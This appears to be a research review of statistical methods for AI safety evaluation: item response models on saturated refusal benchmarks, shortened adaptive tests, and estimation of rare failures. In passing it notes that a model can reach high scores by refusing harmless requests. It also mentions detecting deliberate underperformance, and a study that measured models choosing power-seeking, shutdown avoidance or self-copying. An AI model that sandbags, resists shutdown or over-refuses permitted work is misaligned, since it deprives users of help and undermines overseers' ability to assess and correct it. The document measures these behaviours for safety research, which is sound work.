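An ability estimate might show which of two models is safer when both score near 100%, even though it can't give a failure rate. Two studies from 2026 fitted item response models to real answers on safety benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues report that ability estimates separate models whose scores bunch at the ceiling. Both this study and the one by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that short tests can reproduce the results of long ones. Tests can be shortened, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The separation at the ceiling comes more from the scale used for ability than from new evidence about the models.

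### Where the answers came from

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model (2PL) separately to six benchmarks. They used existing results from Stanford's HELM project for AIR-Bench 2024 (which covers 314 narrow categories of risk), Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. They ran 29 models themselves on two multiple-choice tests, SafetyBench and WMDP, at a cost of about $100. WMDP asks about biology that could help someone build a weapon, and they counted wrong answers as safe, so a higher "ability" on that test means that a model knows less.

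The HELM safety scores depend on two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. HELM also tests both models, so each helps grade its own answers. Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it got the highest grade.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB). OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that look harmful. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and Health-ORSC covers what they call contextual harm. They dropped items with no valid score or no variation, which left 5,067 of the 5,255. They also used the fitted item response models to look for deliberate underperformance and for unannounced changes to hosted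 models.

### Abilities above the ceiling

The evidence that item response models can distinguish between language models with near-perfect scores comes mainly from Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts from people trying to get harmful answers from earlier models. Of the 77 models in Spagliardi and colleagues' data, 67 scored above 0.95 on this benchmark, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. They write that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 "can still differ by nearly five standard units". The 19 models that scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on HarmBench also had a wide range of estimated abilities, and SimpleSafetyTests showed the same effect on a smaller scale. No model scored above 0.95 on the other three benchmarks, so they can't be used to test the claim.

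The Anthropic Red Team benchmark has almost certainly saturated. The Stanford lab AIMS marks it as saturated in its database entry, *Anthropic Red Team*. In a table of HELM scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) compiled, six leading models from six companies all scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on it.

Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 are easy to tell apart on a 1,000-item benchmark, although they look similar because both start with a nine. They correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure, a difference of about six and a half standard errors.

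Converting the scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of passes divided by failures, produces most of the five-unit gap. The log-odds are 3.1 for the first model and 6.9 for the second, a gap of 3.8 units, and calculating them requires no item properties. If every item had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, and there were no prior, ability would equal the log-odds plus a constant. If the discrimination were 0.78 instead, the gap would be 4.9 units.

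The next table shows what log-odds do to small counts. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat the 1,000 prompts as independent trials.

| Failures in 1,000 | Score | Log-odds of passing | 95% range of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.957 | 3.1 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 4.6 | 4.0 to 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 5.8 | 4.7 to 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 5.2 to 10.6 |

By stretching the scale near the ceiling, an item response model also magnifies noise. Going from three failures to one moves a model up by 1.1 units, while going from 45 to 43 moves it up by 0.05. But a difference between three failures and one is weak evidence that one model is safer than another. If two equally safe models have four failures in total, the split will be three to one or four to zero in five cases out of eight. A single mistake by a judge could also account for one of the two failures that separate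 the models.

The size of a gap in ability has no fixed meaning. According to *The Bit Scale*, any transformation of the IRT scale that preserves the order of the test-takers is equally valid. One example it gives is the logistic function, which maps every ability to a value between 0 and 1. On Anthropic Red Team, this function turns abilities of 1.19 and 6.06 into 0.77 and 0.998, which shrinks the gap from 4.87 to 0.23 without changing any predicted answer.

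The "standard units" are standard deviations of the bell-curve prior that Spagliardi and colleagues used, not of the abilities of the models in the study. Under that prior, about 12% of models would have an ability above 1.19, but at least 87% of the models in the study do. The mismatch probably arises because the item difficulties have the same prior. When nearly every model passes nearly every item, high abilities and low difficulties explain the data equally well, but moving 77 abilities away from zero lowers the prior probability less than moving 1,000 difficulties.

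### What the item weights add

Item response theory takes into account how well the items a model failed discriminate, which a raw score ignores. When every model has answered every item, the difficulty of the failed items doesn't affect the ability estimate. A model that fails three hard prompts would get the same estimate as one that fails three prompts almost every model passes, if all six discriminate equally well.

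Any new information at the ceiling therefore depends on the discrimination estimates, which measure how sharply each item separates safe models from unsafe ones. A saturated benchmark provides very little data for these estimates. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) reports an audit of HELM Safety that found mean pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94 on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest. At those rates, five or six of the audit's 81 models fail a typical item, which leaves few failures from which to estimate its discrimination.

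The weights hardly change the order of the models. Spagliardi and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between ability and raw score on all six benchmarks. That figure covers the whole group, including the weak models that any method would rank last, and they don't give one for the 67 models near the top. They also compared the two kinds of score on random subsets of items. With 260 items from Anthropic Red Team, raw scores reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.96, and ability estimates with 0.91. This comparison favours raw scores because the full ranking was based on them.

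*Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* argues that if a test measures one trait, the number of correct answers seems to order people more robustly than a standard item response estimate does. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, fitted an item response model with several abilities to results from 100 language models on 16 benchmarks. The average score was slightly better for ranking models on randomly held-out questions, but the item response model predicted individual answers more accurately, with 79% correct against 70% for a method that used only each model's average.

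On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that the one-parameter model, in which only the number of passes counts, predicted held-out answers far better than the 2PL did. Its log-loss, a penalty for misplaced confidence, was 0.330 against 0.470. The 2PL probably did worse because the fit failed, not because its weights are useless. Judging by their figures, it also matched its own training data worse, although it could have copied the simpler model by giving every item the same discrimination. They had tried twenty starting points on each split of the data. Spagliardi and colleagues used the same software on much the same HarmBench answers, so their fits should be checked for the same problem.

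Neither study reports a direct test, though one would take little effort. Researchers could take only the models that score above 0.95, estimate their abilities from half the items, and check whether those estimates predict failures on the other half better than a simple count does.

### Missing standard errors

Neither paper reports a standard error for any model at the ceiling. Spagliardi and colleagues give the formula for standard errors and use them to choose items for their fixed tests, but they report the range from 1.19 to 6.06 without them.

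Researchers who study people do publish such figures. *Diagnosing Ceiling Effects and Unstable Nonlinearity in Short Ordinal Scales* examines a seven-item questionnaire on children's confidence. In a typical grade 8 sample, 26% of the children gave the highest answer to every item. The standard error was 0.47 for a child of average confidence and 2.06 for a child two standard deviations above average, so the questionnaire reveals little about how confident the second child is.

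Spagliardi and colleagues' equations give a rough standard error at the top of Anthropic Red Team, assuming that the model at 6.06 is the one with a single failure and that the relevant discriminations are about 1. The prior pulls the estimate towards zero. For the answers to balance that pull, the fitted curves must predict about seven failures at an ability of 6.06, six more than the model had. The standard error is then about 0.35.

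The estimate looks precise, but most of the information behind it comes from failures that the curves predicted and that never happened. If seven failures were the right expectation, a model would have one or none less than 1% of the time. With discriminations of 1.5, that probability would be about 4%. The count alone is a better guide to the uncertainty. One failure in 1,000 is consistent with any failure rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%, a range of more than five units of log-odds.

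### How few items reproduce a ranking

The evidence that adaptive selection reduces the number of items needed is stronger. Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and checked how closely a short test's ranking of the ten matched their ranking on the full benchmark. The table gives the number of items adaptive selection needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation that the same number of random items achieved with plain scoring.

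| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

The 99.9% reduction reported in the paper's abstract comes from using six of 5,694 items. But 38 randomly chosen AIR-Bench items, a 99.3% reduction, already gave a correlation of 0.93. Adaptive selection therefore used about 30 fewer prompts per model than random selection. That difference is useful if each prompt is a day-long agent task, but hardly matters if each is a single question.

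On Anthropic Red Team, adaptive selection continued to outperform random selection up to 260 items. A model that fails 2% of the prompts has a 36% chance of passing all 51 in a random sample, which leaves many models tied at a perfect score. An adaptive test instead chooses its 51 prompts from the few that many models fail.

A correlation of 0.90 is also a loose standard for the top of a ranking. If ten models are listed in their true order and first is swapped with second, third with fourth, and so on, every model is one place off, but the rank correlation is still 0.94. A developer can't rely on such a figure to tell which of the two safest models is safer.

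Randomly chosen items did as well as adaptively chosen ones on HarmBench. HELM scores on the benchmark range from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5 in the Future of Life Institute's table, which is evidence against Spagliardi and colleagues' suggestion that the models differ little on it. With models that far apart, almost any 17 prompts will put them in roughly the right order.

SafetyBench is the more worrying exception because adaptive selection did worse there than random selection. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Ten of the 29 models were set aside, which left only 19 for estimating two properties of each of 11,435 items. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* describes discrimination estimates as especially fragile even with 24 models. Adaptive selection favors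 the items with the highest discrimination estimates, so it picks the ones with the largest errors.

Those errors may not be the whole explanation. A fixed test that took items evenly from four bands of difficulty reached 0.84 on SafetyBench with 68 items, compared with 0.68 for the same method without the bands. Choosing items only by information may have concentrated the test in a narrow range of difficulty. The fitting method may be a third cause. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference, a fast approximation. Jiang and colleagues compared it with three other methods in simulations and found that the faster methods could give unreliable rankings when there were few models.

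Spagliardi and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adaptive selection helps more when discrimination varies more between items. They acknowledge that the rule fails on two of the six benchmarks, because SimpleSafetyTests had the least variation but a clear gain, and HarmBench had moderate variation and no gain. The two benchmarks with the most variation are also the two with only 29 models, so some of that variation may be estimation error.

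Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead measured the error in predicting a model's score on the full benchmark. They calibrated on three-quarters of their models and tested on the rest. With about ten adaptive items, the error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random ones, and the rank correlation was 0.92 to 0.94. At 25 items, the error was only 4% to 21% lower. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

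Adaptive testing's advantage over random sampling fades as the number of items grows. The target is an average over all the items, and a random sample estimates it without a statistical model, so its error keeps falling as the sample grows. An adaptive test must convert its ability estimate to a score using the item curves and another fitted curve, and errors in those curves remain however many items the new model answers.

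For a combined score over all eight benchmarks, adaptive selection stayed ahead for longer, and random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each broad trait they found. The refusal test had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. An error of 0.047 is small enough to spot a model that has gone badly wrong during training, but it is nearly as large as the whole ceiling range from 0.95 to 1.00.

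### Three traits instead of one

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated every model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks separately. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could produce the correlations among those estimates. The factor analysis used the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

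The first factor, called refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89 with each other and correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with abilities on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The second factor, truthfulness, combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to strictness. The third, contextual harm, combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC and has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

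The third factor has the weakest support. One standard criterion kept only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. Its name also fits poorly, since AdvBench consists of blunt harmful requests with no context. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching strings of text, while the others use some kind of trained model as the judge, so the factor could partly reflect how models word their refusals.

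The negative link matters when interpreting a score near the ceiling, because a model can reach one by refusing more of everything. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard without reversing any scores, the negative link made the benchmarks partly cancel out, and 25 adaptive items recovered the resulting ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to measure, but it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would rank first. Deciding what counts as a good score therefore takes a judgment that can't be made from the correlations between benchmarks alone.

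The trade-off is a tendency across these 134 models, and individual models can avoid it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, handled both harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly in Anthropic's own tests.

Even a single benchmark can mix several traits. Stewart and colleagues divided HarmBench into direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. An item response model with a separate ability for each type predicted held-out answers better than any of their single-ability models (log-loss 0.258, against 0.322 for the best of them). The copyright ability was the most distinct, with a correlation of only 0.45 with the ability for direct requests. They suggest that whether a language model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on what it memorised. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench, so an adaptive test that doesn't control for content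 could give many of them to one language model and few to another.

The mixture also distorts comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single HarmBench ability, the two groups still had different pass rates on 13 of 398 items. When they used a separate ability for each kind of request, the groups differed on only one item. They caution that the separate abilities may have absorbed real differences between the developers. The sample was also small, with 21 models from one developer and 11 from the other.

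Ai2's analysis found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Scores on HarmBench and other jailbreak tests correlated mostly with the safety dimension. BBQ, HELM Safety's set of social bias questions, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and almost not at all with safety. WMDP, scored so that ignorance counts as safe, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. Spagliardi and colleagues' "safety ability" on WMDP therefore comes close to measuring how weak a model is. Ai2 notes that the dimensions depend on which benchmarks are included, which may be why its two don't match Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' three.

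### What agreement with the full benchmark leaves out

Both studies evaluate a short test by how closely it reproduces the full benchmark's results. If the full benchmark predicts behaviour in deployment poorly, an accurate short version will too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that their reduced tests don't show that a benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

Model rankings can change between easy and hard prompts. In the original HELM Safety tests, Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench with and without a machine-generated string of text meant to break down refusals. Adding the string lowered Claude 3 Haiku's score from 0.913 to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.849 to 0.765. A more precise ability estimate from the plain prompts would have made people more confident in ranking Haiku above GPT-4o mini, even though Haiku scored lower on the harder prompts.

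Similarly, Anthropic Red Team and HarmBench rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest Anthropic Red Team score in the Future of Life Institute's table, a rounded 1.00, but scores 0.65 on HarmBench, well below GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. HarmBench's copyright prompts may explain part of the difference. Still, a finer ranking of the top models on Anthropic Red Team would put Gemini first.

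Another gap is language, because Spagliardi and colleagues dropped all non-English prompts for simplicity. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) starts from the finding that models behave less safely in languages other than English. It fits an item response model to 61 model configurations in ten languages, with separate terms for how hard a prompt is, how hard the language is to process, and any extra weakness on a given prompt in a given language. An English-only calibration has no data on the last two terms.

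Neither study's full-benchmark scores measure how often a model fails when many people send the same prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. A model that responds unsafely 5% of the time at ordinary settings can get a perfect score under this setup.

Even at temperature zero, the results weren't fully repeatable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried 16 hosted models again on items they had picked in advance, a typical model's result changed on 2.8% of the Do-Not-Answer items. On TruthfulQA, where a response passes if it is similar enough to a reference answer, 25% changed. At a rate of 2.8%, 28 results would change on a 1,000-item test, far more than the one to three failures that separate models at the very top of the Anthropic Red Team benchmark.

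The last gap, perhaps the widest for a frontier developer, concerns future models. Both studies tested their short versions on models drawn at random from the same pool, so older and newer models appeared on both sides of the split. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that all the item properties may change when the test-takers change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that future models "will require their own calibration and validation". Their pool was already behind the frontier when they published in August 2026. The strongest Claude model in the cross-benchmark analysis was Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 generation appeared only in mini and nano versions.

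## Experiments that estimate rare failures directly

Even a full benchmark of a few thousand items provides little information about failures that happen once in 100,000 uses, so several research teams have tried to measure rare failure rates directly. They have succeeded for events as rare as one in a billion, but only on small models and only for events whose true probability they could determine another way.

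A failure can be rare because it takes an unusual input, or because the model only occasionally responds badly to an ordinary one. Suppose two models each fail once in 10,000 uses on average. The brittle model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, while the erratic model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any prompt. Sending 10,000 different prompts gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, whichever model is tested. Sending a single prompt 10,000 times gives the same chance with the erratic model but almost none with the brittle one, because the evaluator would have to pick a prompt that causes failure. Real models can be both brittle and erratic, so most experiments hold one source of chance fixed and study the other.

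### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

Kim and colleagues looked for rare inputs that make models fail at school arithmetic, which has clear right answers. They turned nine word problems into templates with slots for names, objects and numbers, which gave roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. To filter out random errors, they had each model answer every problem several times and scored only the majority answer.

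The failures that remained after the vote clustered on a few values. The question in one template is how many of a juggler's balls are blue golf balls, and the blue fraction can take 31 values. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one of them, the model correctly reduced the problem to 84 × 2/7 but gave the result as 12 instead of 24. A single value also accounted for 86% of Qwen's failures on one template and 81% of Gemini's on another.

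To exploit this clustering, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns where the failures are and samples more of them:

1. Draw problems at random, with every value in every slot equally likely.
2. Keep the problems that the model fails, and weight them to correct for any oversampling.
3. For each slot, calculate each value's share of the failures, and move its sampling probability a tenth of the way towards that share.
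4. Repeat for ten rounds, mix in a fixed share of ordinary random problems, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

In the juggling problem, 2/7 starts with a sampling probability of 1 in 31, or about 3%. If failures turn up in every round and 82% of them involve 2/7, its probability reaches about 55% after ten rounds.

The median saving was 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and template that still had failures under the largest vote. The largest saving, 156-fold, was an outlier. It came from Gemini on one template with a vote of 16 answers, and it fell to 1.06-fold with a vote of 4 because random slips then made up more of the failures.

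Majority voting matters for safety because a user sees one response, not the majority answer from 16. Pooling more answers means the estimate takes less compute but moves it further from what users experience. On one template, Qwen's failure rate was 0.15% when voting over 4 answers and 0.06% when voting over 16. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well without voting.

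The experiment found differences that a ceiling would hide. On a template about fish, with votes of 16, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time, Gemini 0.033% and Qwen 0.061%. All three models were more than 99.9% reliable, yet Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b, and their 99% confidence intervals don't overlap. But the ranking didn't carry over to other templates. On a template about placing objects on trays, Qwen never failed under the same vote, while gpt-oss-20b failed 0.16% of the time. So a difference in rare failures on one kind of problem is weak evidence about which model is more reliable in general.

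The lowest failure rate Kim and colleagues could estimate was 0.017%, 17 times what the "five nines" reliability in their title allows. In nine of the 27 combinations of model and template, they saw no failures in about 100,000 problems, so the cross-entropy method had no failures to use in adapting its sampling. The method needs fewer samples to measure a failure rate precisely, but it doesn't make the first failure easier to find. If a model fails once in a million problems, ten rounds of 100,000 random draws will produce about one failure.

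Harmful requests also don't come as templates with a short list of values for each slot. To extend the method to safety guardrails, as Kim and colleagues propose, someone would first have to describe the space of harmful requests in a form the method can search.

### Reaching the tail in steps

An evaluator whose first sample contains no failures can learn from near misses instead, as long as there is a scale on which to rank them. Engineers do this with nested-event simulation (also called subset simulation), which splits one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

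P(target) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(target | last level)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to responses that run on too long or repeat themselves endlessly, using a method they call RareTrap. Both failures waste computing power and can be measured on a natural scale.

Their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, shows how the steps work. The target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They sent 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. Starting from those 100 prompts, they made small random changes to get 900 new trials, and kept a change only if the response still had at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set had at least 1,719 tokens. The next cut-off was 8,118 tokens, and in the set after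 that, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. The whole run took 3,700 trials. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced one or two such responses on average.

RareTrap needs only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of the prompts. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used all 20,000 tokens and the model returned no visible text. The comparison with Claude is rough because the reasoning settings differ and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts for Claude.

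These rates apply to 40-token prompts that Eshra and colleagues generated from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. Ordinary users rarely type anything similar. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 overran on 55% of the prompts made with one surrogate and 0.9% of those made with another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled reference measures and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

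A fixed set of strange prompts can still help compare models. Under the same surrogate, the share of overlong responses ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open-weight models. Eshra and colleagues also compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer events.

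Harmful behaviour is harder to rank than length. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. It is clear whether the agent did so, but no natural score measures how close it came. If a judge returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and every response in the first sample is safe, all the prompts tie, leaving no top tenth to build on. An evaluator could rank prompts by their probability of drawing an unsafe response, but measuring that probability requires sending each prompt many times.

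### The same request 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to five small open-weight models. They took the requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreaks, but used no jailbreaks. For comparison, they also collected one response per request with the model always choosing its most probable next word. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

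| Model | One response per request | 10,000 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on single responses. With more responses per request, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 responses per request it gave them to more. A test with 100 responses per request would have ranked Llama as safer, although it did worse on this measure with larger samples.

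The 74% is a share of requests, not a failure rate. A request that draws a harmful response once in 10,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of being included in that share. Llama's average failure rate on these requests could therefore be as low as about 0.013%, or much higher. The experiment shows that most of the refusals were not certain, but a company would need the failure rate for each request to know how often the model complies.

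The judge's errors matter more here than on an ordinary benchmark. If it wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, it will produce at least one false alarm on 63% of the requests. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest this judge's false-alarm rate was lower. Even if every hit for that model were a false alarm, the rate would be about 2 in 100,000, which would account for only 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. This assumes the judge is no more likely to wrongly flag Llama's responses than Olmo's.

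### Fewer samples from altered copies

Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, with responses from altered copies of each model, which fail more often. Most estimates from 1,000 responses by an altered copy agreed with those from 10,000 responses by the original model. The researchers report that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 were enough to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000.

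They also tested two models on 40 harmless but leading questions, 20 meant to invite flattery and 20 meant to invite made-up facts. Estimates from the altered copies were at least as accurate as those from direct sampling at every sample size. Their advantage was larger for flattery, which was the rarer failure.

The comparison can't show how accurate the method is for very rare failures. If a request has a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 direct responses contain about ten failures, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no direct failures, so the comparison only covers rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and nobody could confirm that rate by direct sampling.

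Yang and colleagues got around this by choosing events whose probability they could calculate accurately. In most of their experiments, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at every step, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the chosen one to appear. For each continuation, they added up

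Σ P(chosen token comes next | text so far)

over all the steps until the token appeared or the text ended. The average of this sum over many continuations equals the true probability of the event. Every continuation contributes something, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, the standard error of these reference values was only about 1% of the value. By counting appearances, the researchers would have needed about 100 billion continuations to get within 10% for a one-in-a-billion event.

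They used these references to test 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. They measured how many samples a method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For events with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token continuations from GPT-2 Small, the altered copies needed about 1,100 samples, while direct sampling needed about 92 million.

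The figure for direct sampling follows from the rule of three, since the estimate stays at zero until the event occurs. Yang and colleagues had to make a separate altered copy for each event, and including this step reduced the improvement over direct sampling to about 950-fold. That figure applies to a loose standard of accuracy, under which an estimate of one in a million would pass if the true rate were anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million.

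For less rare events, the altered copies often weren't worth making. Yang and colleagues tested five events in which three given words all had to appear, in any order. Using an altered copy always took fewer samples than direct sampling, by a factor of 1.8 to 196. But when the compute for making the copies was included, direct sampling took less compute for every event except the rarest, which had a probability of about 4 in a million. For the most common event, at about 7 in 1,000, the altered copy took almost 150 times as much compute as direct sampling.

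None of these events is a serious harm. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could check the answers, and they knew exactly what to look for in each case. A developer could use the same approach for a failure it can describe in advance, but not for one nobody has thought of.

### From one wording to many

A precise failure rate for one prompt may say little about the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the new versions more effective. One request asks for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

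| Model | Estimated failure rate, original wording | Estimated failure rate, worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 rewordings, not a typical one. But the worst wording can account for most of the average failure rate. If the original wording and its 25 rewordings were equally common among users, and Phi-4 failed only on the worst one, its average failure rate would be 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the rate for the original wording. Testing many wordings a moderate number of times may therefore be more useful than testing one wording exhaustively.

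Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst query will be when a model gets many more queries than the evaluator can test. They start with the probability p that a given query draws the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and maxima, the highest of many independent values tends to follow one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a score ψ is

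S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. For high scores, the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny, this simplifies to

ln S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β

which is a straight line. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that one query in n exceeds, so set S(ψ) = 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = μ + β ln n

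(The version of this step printed in the paper has one sign reversed.) Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives

−ln p(n) = exp(−μ) × n^(−β)

so every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

If the worst of 100 queries has a probability p of one in a million of drawing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two-thirds of its value. If it falls by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in queries, p will be about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A small test that produces no harmful responses can therefore indicate that some queries in a larger set would produce them regularly. But the forecast is sensitive to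 the data. If p for the worst of 1,000 queries were 1 in 32,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 340.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They generated 100,000 queries for each topic, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared it with the actual worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

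The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. Since 72% were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 on average, a factor of about 2,500. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so these errors rarely meant overlooking a query that would fail often.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. This supports fitting only the highest scores, because typical queries are a poor guide to the worst ones.

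The main results use a proxy for harm. For each topic, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. They could calculate this without sampling responses, but a response with the same information in different words didn't count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the keyword would appear in more than half of the responses to the worst query.

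They also tried the method on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, using 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Forecasts matter most when no prompt in the test has made the misaligned choice more likely than not, and in those cases the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve method.

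Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence with their own estimates for each query. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst failure rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request almost certainly ended up in both groups. Predicting results for new requests would be harder.

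All of these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond their test, whereas a popular model gets billions of queries. There is no evidence yet that the line stays straight that far out.

### How to score the estimators

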